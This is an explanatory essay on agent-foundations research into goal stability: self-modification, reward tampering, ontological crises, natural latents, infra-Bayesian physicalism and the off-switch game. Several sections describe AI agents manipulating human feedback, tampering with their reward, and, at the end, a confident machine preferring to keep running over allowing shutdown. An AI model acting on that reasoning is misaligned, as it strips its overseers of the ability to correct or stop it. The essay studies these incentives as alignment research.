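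The agent may still be able to steer the update. Suppose the person is equally likely to want the sandwich at home or at work. Delivering it home is worth 1 if they want it there, delivering it to work is worth 0.4 if they want it there, and a delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing. If the drone asks an honest question, it delivers to the right place, which is worth 0.7 on average. If it asks a leading question, the person always answers "home". When the drone's rule is to take every answer at face value, it expects 1 from the leading question and asks it. When the rule is to treat answers as evidence about what the person already wanted, the drone learns nothing from a leading question and expects only 0.5 from going home, so it asks the honest question.

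Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when some kinds of agent have an incentive to influence what they learn, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive. Dewey's formula therefore avoids this problem only if the designers choose a suitable learning rule.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* gives precise conditions under which an agent does not change its own goal. In the paper's model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have on the next turn. Changing the utility function also changes the policy, because later versions of the agent will pursue the new goal. The agent can make any change at any time. Utility lies between 0 and 1 on each turn.

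The paper compares three ways for an agent to value an action on turn $t$:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\,\pi_{t+2},\,\ldots}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\Big]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each turn by the utility function it will have after that turn's action. The ignorant agent scores every turn by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will determine all its later choices, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but knows that the modified policies $\pi_{t+1}, \pi_{t+2}, \ldots$ will determine its later choices.

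Suppose an agent plays one game of chess per turn, gets a utility of 1 for each win, and discounts future utility by $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn. It wins 60% of its games, so keeping its goal is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that it would have no reason to play well, and would win only 10% of its games. The change doesn't affect the current game, so it is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.5$ according to the original goal.

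| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

The paper proves a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal, because it yields $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have exactly the same value. This agent has no incentive to modify itself but may do so by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

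The realistic agent keeps acting on its original goal. If its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then on every history $h$ that it actually reaches,

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

In other words, whatever policy the agent has adopted by turn $t$, its actions are as good as the original policy's would have been, judged by the original goal. The proof works one turn at a time. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that would lead to a bad action after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so it would expect less utility from that policy than from $\pi_1$, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster, and the utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification.

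Here, modelling the agent as part of its world helps specify a safe goal. If an agent can't modify itself, the three formulas give the same value, so a designer using a dualistic model would have no reason to prefer one to another. Once self-modification is possible, the same utility function can produce an agent that plays chess or one that drops chess as a goal, depending on the formula.

The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the world's response depends on the agent's modifications. This excludes program games, in which other players read the agent's code. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. A realistic agent may decide to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

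### Small mistakes in optimising

The realistic agent's protection also depends on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose initial policy falls short of the best possible one by at most $\varepsilon$ in expected discounted utility. They proved that by turn $t$ its expected loss can be as large as about

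$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The agent values a loss of $\delta$ on turn $t$ at only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ today, so a modification that does great harm far in the future can count as a small mistake now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem's limit on the loss reaches the maximum possible loss of 10 by turn 67, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the agent's performance from then on.

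The losses from errors in the goal or from inaccurate beliefs don't grow over time this way. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per turn, its loss never exceeds $2 \times 0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.2$, however long it runs. An imperfect optimiser can accept a modification that makes its successors much worse at choosing, whereas a perfect one never accepts a modification it judges to be worse.

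Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and don't expect every such agent to decline this far. Their result matters less if the designer really cares as little about the distant future as the discounting implies. But designers often use discounting only because long-term planning is hard to compute, and in that case they still care about the later losses.

### Following the incentive through a diagram

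*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to find where an incentive to tamper comes from. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to something it maximises. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

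Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $S_2$ the state of the world on the next turn, $\Theta_2$ the reward function installed by then, and $R_2$ the reward. Designers want the agent to work through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. An ordinary reinforcement learner also has the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2,$$

so it may gain by changing the reward function. Scoring all future states with the present function $\Theta_1$ removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward. But if the agent takes its own later choices into account, another path remains:

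$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The next reward function will guide the next action, so this agent, like the realistic agent, has a reason to keep that function as it is. If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions, this path of influence disappears too, and the agent has no reason to change or protect the function.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world. The designers want diamonds, but their reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

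- An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
- An agent that wants to preserve its present reward function avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that ignores how a new reward function would change its later choices neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. It ends up collecting diamonds.

The diamond-collecting agent corresponds to the ignorant agent in the chess example. Indifference to self-modification was a defect in the chess example because the agent might damage itself, but here it lets people correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

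These conclusions hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the function, for example, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. For the agent that preserves its function, the conclusion also requires that changes to the function carry no information about the world.

Another solution is to make the intended reward function an unknown fact that the agent can't change. The agent then treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. In the grid world, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. Its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative, which is usually good but could include interrogating the user by force. The agent also never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to specify how feedback relates to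 it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

None of this stops the agent from tampering with the information that the reward function receives. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on the full history can prevent this if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But designers who knew the policy could program it directly. They could instead base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, but this works only if the beliefs are accurate and the reward function interprets them correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that an agent with inaccurate beliefs has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol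 for a hair dryer.

### A safeguard for a learning system

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical way for a learner to judge the future by its present goal. The learner treats each new experience as a proposed change to itself. It trains one temporary copy of itself with the experience and another without it, then scores both copies' behaviour with its present estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

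In one game, an agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. An ordinary learner keeps returning for the bonus and pushes the box down. The safeguarded learner rejects the experiences that would teach it to do this. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the safeguarded learner performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

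The method also limits the loss from estimation errors. If the learner's estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for both copies, the copy trained on an accepted experience can be worse than the other by at most $2\varepsilon$, because each estimate can be wrong by $\varepsilon$.

But the safeguard can only protect an estimate that is already good. If the estimate already assigns high reward to an exploit, the safeguard won't block it. The learner therefore needs some initial experience free of exploits, and without it the method did no better than ordinary learning. A learner with a frozen initial reward model and no check matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the check mattered only where the frozen model contained errors.

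In another game, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. As with Dewey's agent, the safeguard protected the scoring function but not its input, so it worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket couldn't fool.

### When the goal is someone else's judgement

Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) separates an easy wireheading problem from a hard one. The problem is easy when the designers already have the utility function, because the agent can use it directly to judge possible futures, as Dewey proposed. The designers then don't need to punish the agent for tampering or make it believe that tampering is impossible. The realistic agent's theorem confirms that this works for an agent that optimises perfectly and foresees the effects of its modifications.

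A goal is hard to protect when it is whatever some person or process would endorse, and nobody can write that down as a function. An agent meant to satisfy a person may find it easier to change what satisfies them. A reinforcement learner maximises "whatever the function in the box returns", while Dewey's agent maximises the function itself. Demski compares this difference to the one between using a phrase and mentioning it. Designers have only a description of human values, not a function they could give the agent.

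An agent can face the hard problem even if its goal has an exact definition and no one can physically tamper with it. In Demski's example, an AI's goal is to do what an imaginary society would decide is best after deliberating under ideal conditions. The society doesn't exist, so the AI can't bribe or threaten its members. The AI also can't compute the whole deliberation, so it has to reason about the likely result. It then works out that the imaginary society would create an exact copy of the AI to help it decide. The copy runs the same program and makes the same decisions, so the AI's choices affect the definition of its own goal.

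Suppose the society will endorse either a demanding goal, of which the AI can achieve only 60%, or an easy one, which it can achieve completely. The society endorses the demanding goal if the copy advises it honestly and the easy one if the copy manipulates it. An AI that accounts for its influence through the copy chooses manipulation, because that raises its score from 0.6 to 1. It judges every option by the definition its designers gave it, and it doesn't alter its code or its observations.

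Demski suggests that a rule like the one in causal decision theory or Armstrong's indifference could block this. The AI would hold its beliefs about the goal fixed while it compares its actions. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the society would endorse the demanding goal. Working towards that goal is worth $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and working towards the easy one is worth $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Manipulating the society adds nothing, because the AI uses the same 90% for every action it compares.

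This rule conflicts with the reasoning that helped agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent cooperates because it treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice. Here, the designers want the agent to ignore the same kind of evidence. So they need a rule that accounts for copies in the world but not copies in the definition of the goal. Stating that rule precisely raises the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

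The rule also makes the AI indifferent to manipulating the society rather than honest with it. The copy neither gains nor loses by misleading the society, so it might still do so by accident. If the AI expected this and gave the demanding goal only a 10% chance, it would compare 0.06 with 0.9 and pursue the easy goal. An indifferent agent may also build a helper that isn't indifferent. Similar weaknesses affect attempts to make a machine indifferent to being shut down.

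With real people, the influence is physical, and holding the goal fixed means asking what they would have wanted if the machine had left them alone. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This removes its incentive to manipulate people into wanting something easier. But a medical AI can change what a patient wants either by telling them about a drug's side effects or by frightening them into refusing treatment. If the AI follows the patient's earlier wishes in both cases, it protects them from the scare but also ignores what they have learned. To distinguish the two cases, it would have to know which influences the patient would endorse, which is part of the goal its designers couldn't write down.

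## What does a goal refer to when the agent's picture of the world changes?

A goal can lose its meaning even if nobody tampers with it. Soares's diamond maker, for example, scores outcomes by counting bonded carbon atoms. Suppose its designers give it a model in which atoms are indivisible and come in types, one of which is "carbon". The agent then learns nuclear physics and switches to a better model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model has the type "carbon", so the utility function has nothing to count.

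A person would say that a carbon atom is any atom with six protons and keep pursuing the same goal. The agent can do this only if it has a rule for translating its goal into its new picture of the world. The rule has to cover questions that didn't arise before, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, since its atoms slowly turn into nitrogen.

Without the rule, the utility function might return zero whenever it finds no carbon, so all futures under the new physics would score the same. An agent that is 99.9% sure of the new physics would base every choice on the other 0.1% and do whatever would produce the most diamond if atoms were indivisible after all.

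### Translating a utility function

De Blanc (2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent changes its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. AIXI never has such a crisis because its goal concerns only its reward signal, but de Blanc wants agents with goals about the world itself.

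He proposes a way to translate the goal instead. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A map $\phi$ assigns to every state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old states to new ones and needn't be an exact inverse.

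Good maps let each model simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent could translate its state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, de Blanc's aim is to minimise

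$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched the new left and right ends to the old ones, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle position to the old second and third with a probability of about a half each. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, as hoped.

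If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would make the new middle position worth about 0.5, and nothing about the corridor shows whether that is right. The method matches states by what they predict, which may not be what made them valuable. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also needs both models written out in full and a utility for every state of the old one. It therefore transfers a goal only when the new model is small and closely resembles the old one.

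### Finding the goal in a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, leaves the agent to look for its goal in whatever model it learns. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, the agent first infers the most probable program $q$ for its environment, with a prior that favours short programs. This program has internal states that the agent can't observe. The agent then averages over what those states may have been:

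$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the internal states. Since the designers don't know $q$ in advance, they can't write $u_q$ directly. They write specifications for the agent to match to parts of the program, such as "John Smith" and his "health". These could include text, images or sounds.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. The agent can see two of them and earns utility for guessing the third, which is specified as "the variable that is not observed". Exactly one variable in the learned model fits that description. The agent could use a delusion box to fake its observations, but it doesn't because that would make its guesses worse. This depends on the environment being slightly random, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model could stop observing without losing utility.

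The scheme assumes that the specification matches exactly one thing in the learned model. Hibbard admits that it might match several things or none. If it matches none, the agent fails or keeps searching. If designers know nothing about the environment, a model-based goal is impossible. He thinks they know enough about the physical world to write flexible specifications, but he takes the matching algorithm for granted.

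A specification that described diamond by its hardness, its crystal structure and how it burns would probably survive the discovery of nuclear physics, because it doesn't depend on a label in the old model. Hibbard's approach therefore meets the reference requirement for things that designers can describe well enough to identify in any accurate model. For goals such as a person's happiness, most of the difficulty is in matching the description to the right part of the agent's model.

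### Values defined in someone else's model

The designers' values also depend on their own models of the world. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats a person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility. Even for such a reasoner, utility depends mostly on latent variables, which are quantities that the person infers rather than observes. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care how these things really are. Someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

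Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts themselves to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. Since ghosts do not exist, it is unclear what a machine serving this person should do. If the machine uses the person's model of the world, it will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

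Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds, some of which have a genocide under way. The person ranks a world low if mass graves appear in the news but doesn't notice the other genocides, so the AI learns to keep genocides out of the news. To rank the AI's actions instead, people would have to predict the consequences. An action also may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted those of premodern thinkers.

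The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a latent variable, and to say what "corresponds" means. De Blanc's method can't solve this directly, because nobody can write out a person's model. Wentworth thinks some concepts have a counterpart in the world. The concept of a tree follows a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could notice this too.

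### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this observation into a theorem. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same world. They agree on the probabilities of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. A latent $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. In other words, $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two have in common.
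- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so measuring it in one gives its value in the other. Given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

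The central result is that any latent satisfying the mediation condition determines every latent satisfying the redundancy condition. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Given any value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

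The translation theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Under that assumption, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is the result above. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for what $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Being a function of both is the redundancy condition.

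This also applies when the conditions hold only approximately. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The bias mediates exactly. Either batch nearly always reveals the more common side, with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left over. The coin's bias therefore determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

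For the diamond maker, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be measurements of the two halves of a uniform stone. If either half alone shows whether the stone is diamond, then "diamond" is a redundant latent. Any new model that explains everything the halves have in common must determine whether the stone is diamond, even if it contains nothing called carbon. So for this kind of goal, the theorem guarantees that the new model contains what the old goal referred to.

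The theorem doesn't show how to work out which words refer to which latents, and Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to do that "hard work". The theorem also assumes exact agreement about the observables. In a reply to a comment on the online post of *Natural Latents*, one of its authors concedes that they have no version for approximate agreement, though there are partial ways around this. An agent changes its theory of physics because the old one made wrong predictions, so the guarantee covers only the observations on which the old and new theories agree.

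The bound is also an average over situations, weighted by their probability under the models. A yes-or-no property could be completely ambiguous in one situation out of ten and still stay within 0.12 bits. An agent that makes as much diamond as it can will produce materials that were rare or unknown before, and the ambiguity could be worst for these materials. Ambiguity about carbon-14 diamonds, for example, would hardly affect the average.

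Natural latents therefore suit goals about properties that show up in many places, such as temperature, materials and perhaps species. They are less useful for much of what people value. The commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to revealing, such as whether a stranger's smile is sincere.

### Goals about which computations run

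*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead defines the goal in terms that stay the same whatever the agent learns about physics. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for cases where one can't assume that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this position because it is smaller than its world. The theory therefore gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution under which that plan does worst. For instance, if it believes only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, it plans a picnic as if the chance were 60%.

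Kosoy and Appel considered giving each physical theory its own map to the terms the designers use to define value. They rejected this because such a map can make contrived hypotheses simple. For example, "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles" is very complicated as physics, but becomes simple once the agent has a map that picks out paperclips. They propose instead that value is a property of the computations the physical world carries out.

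Let $\Gamma$ be the set of conceivable "computational universes", each assigning an output to every program. Let $\Phi$ be the set of physical states, which can differ between theories. The agent starts with beliefs about pairs $(\gamma, \varphi)$ of a computational universe and a physical state. The bridge transform adds a third element $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that are consistent with what physically happens. If every universe in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the program is running somewhere. If $\alpha$ contains one universe where 7 × 9 is 16 and another where it is 42, then nothing that happens depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator.

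Roughly, the transform allows a combination $(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$ only if the agent would still consider the physical state possible after replacing $\gamma$ with any other member of $\alpha$. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of the program not running is one minus the distance between the lamp's two distributions, here $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, that maximum would be 1.

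The agent's goal is a loss function $L(\gamma, \alpha)$ that it tries to keep low. The function doesn't refer to physical states, so the agent can change its theory of physics without translating its goal. To specify a goal about diamonds, the designers choose a theory of physics that can define diamond and write programs that simulate that theory. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the physical world runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar construction for patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world with fixed rules, and sketch the one for diamonds. They leave open what to do if the theory of physics involves chance.

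This meets the formal part of the reference requirement better than the other proposals, but only for some goals. A sufficiently exact computer simulation of a diamond would count as a diamond, because it runs the same computation as a real one. That may be acceptable for a goal about minds, if simulated people matter as much as other people, but a diamond maker is supposed to produce physical diamonds. The chosen theory must also be accurate enough that the world runs the computations it describes. If the designers chose a theory of indivisible atoms, a world of protons and electrons might never run those computations exactly, and by the agent's standard there would be no diamonds. Kosoy and Appel suggest using an incomplete theory that leaves some events undetermined, but they don't show that this is enough. For human values, they imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit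 in the brain, but nobody has written that theory down.

### When more can never be worse

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but it can never rule this out, because, as Kosoy and Appel explain, a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further computations. Suppose an agent that plans for the worst case assigns a loss of 1 if a program that simulates a suffering person is running, and 0 otherwise. Every hypothesis leaves open that the program is running, so every plan has a worst-case loss of 1, and this loss never affects what the agent does.

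The only goals that can guide such an agent are ones for which more computation is never worse:

$$\alpha \subseteq \alpha' \;\Rightarrow\; L(\gamma, \alpha) \le L(\gamma, \alpha').$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means that the world settles more facts about computations, and under Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle, this can never make an outcome worse. Destroying everything is therefore always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world can never make things worse, however terrible that world is. An agent that cares only about its own experience must treat its death as the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel note weighs against getting it to shut down. People's values don't seem to work this way, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy later called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

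In the original post, Kosoy and Appel reply that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that the formalism may be wrong. They also argue that a monotonic AI would usually choose well by human standards. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and allowing something worse, but it would be limited to those options only if something had already gone badly wrong. This defence assumes the AI has no reason to create bad worlds alongside good ones, and they say it needs more careful analysis.

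*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the condition that a goal can't count a running computation as bad. Its new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the fewest programs run, so the agent can conclude that a program isn't running. However, more information no longer always narrows the agent's beliefs. For example, an agent that knows nothing about how a program's output relates to the physical world concludes that the program isn't running. If it then becomes certain of the output, it concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out. The theory can express a much wider class of goals than before, but it has no results yet on how well such an agent would learn, so nobody has shown that the agent could learn enough about the world to pursue those goals reliably.

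### Histories that end

An agent can also come to believe that its history might stop. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability lost when programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that AIXI treats death like entering a state where it receives zero reward forever, although nobody chose that value. If all other rewards are negative, death gives the highest reward available, so the agent has a reason to seek it.

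*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories, so the designers have to decide what an ended history is worth. If the missing probability represents death, they can choose any value. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the real chance of dying. It might only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The agent would then be ignorant of what comes next, and could spread the missing probability over the possible continuations in any way. The paper studies a cautious rule, the Choquet integral, which puts all of it on the worst continuation.

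The choice can reverse what an agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but has a one-half chance of ending the history first. The reward on turn $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an ended history earns nothing more, always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

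so the agent prefers action 1. But the lowest reward in this world is 1, not 0. Under the cautious rule, the agent therefore counts on at least 1 per turn after the predictions stop. Always choosing action 2 is then worth $1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$, and the agent prefers it. If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the two interpretations agree.

The cautious rule has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This isn't generally true when designers choose the value of death freely. But the rule also restricts the goal, much as the monotonicity principle does. It gives an ended history the same value as its worst possible continuation, so the designers can't rank ending above that continuation. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

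An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Suppose the agent can press a button once, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$ on turn $t$, and doesn't discount the future. It should press eventually, but waiting one more turn is always better, so no policy is optimal.

Wyeth and Hutter's framework covers any goal that meets this condition, but the utility is a function of actions and percepts. The framework alone therefore doesn't make a goal refer to diamonds rather than to evidence of diamonds. Hibbard's utility is also a function of the history, once the agent has inferred a model from it, and a discounted sum of such utilities is continuous, so it meets the condition. An agent in Wyeth and Hutter's framework could therefore pursue a goal about the world outside its percepts, if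 its designers could supply the matching algorithm that Hibbard assumed.

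## Can the agent learn its goal from people and accept correction?

Nobody has written down human values in a form that Hibbard's matching algorithm or any other algorithm could use. Designers could instead give a machine the goal of doing what certain people want, and have it learn from those people what they want. Such a machine might also let them switch it off, because it could learn something about its goal from their decision to do so.

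In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a version in which both players see everything else about the world, so the machine is uncertain only about what the human wants.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small game of this kind. A robot has thought of an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can take the action without asking the human, for a utility of $U$, switch itself off, for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the off switch.

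A rational human allows the action only when it does some good. Waiting therefore beats the better of the robot's other two options by

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, waiting is worth

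$$0.6(1-e) - 2 \times 0.4\,e = 0.6 - 1.4e.$$

So waiting is the best option if $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. Now suppose the robot becomes 95% sure the action is good. Acting at once is worth 0.85 and waiting is worth $0.95 - 1.05e$, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below about 9.5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of human error makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

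$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain and if the human's choices closely follow the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other patterns of human error.

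A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. Designers also can't secure deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful to its user.

All of this depends on a link between the human's choice and $U$. If the robot models the off switch as a random event, as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, waiting never beats the better of its other two options. An agent with a reflective oracle models people as part of its environment, so it would defer to them only if its model connected their behaviour with its goal.

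### Deference that fades

If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot stops waiting once it is about 97% sure that the action is good. A robot that keeps learning could therefore become sure enough to stop letting people correct it. The MIRI essay *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as the main objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty to make it accept correction.

For example, suppose a machine assigns a probability of one third to each of three goals being the right one, and believes that people know which it is. If it picks a goal at random, it fully achieves the right one a third of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If it lets people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves, they achieve 70% of it. The machine prefers shutdown, 0.7 to 0.33, although people are less capable than it is. But it may also be able to watch people until it knows the right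 goal and then pursue that goal itself. This is worth 1, so the machine prefers to keep running.

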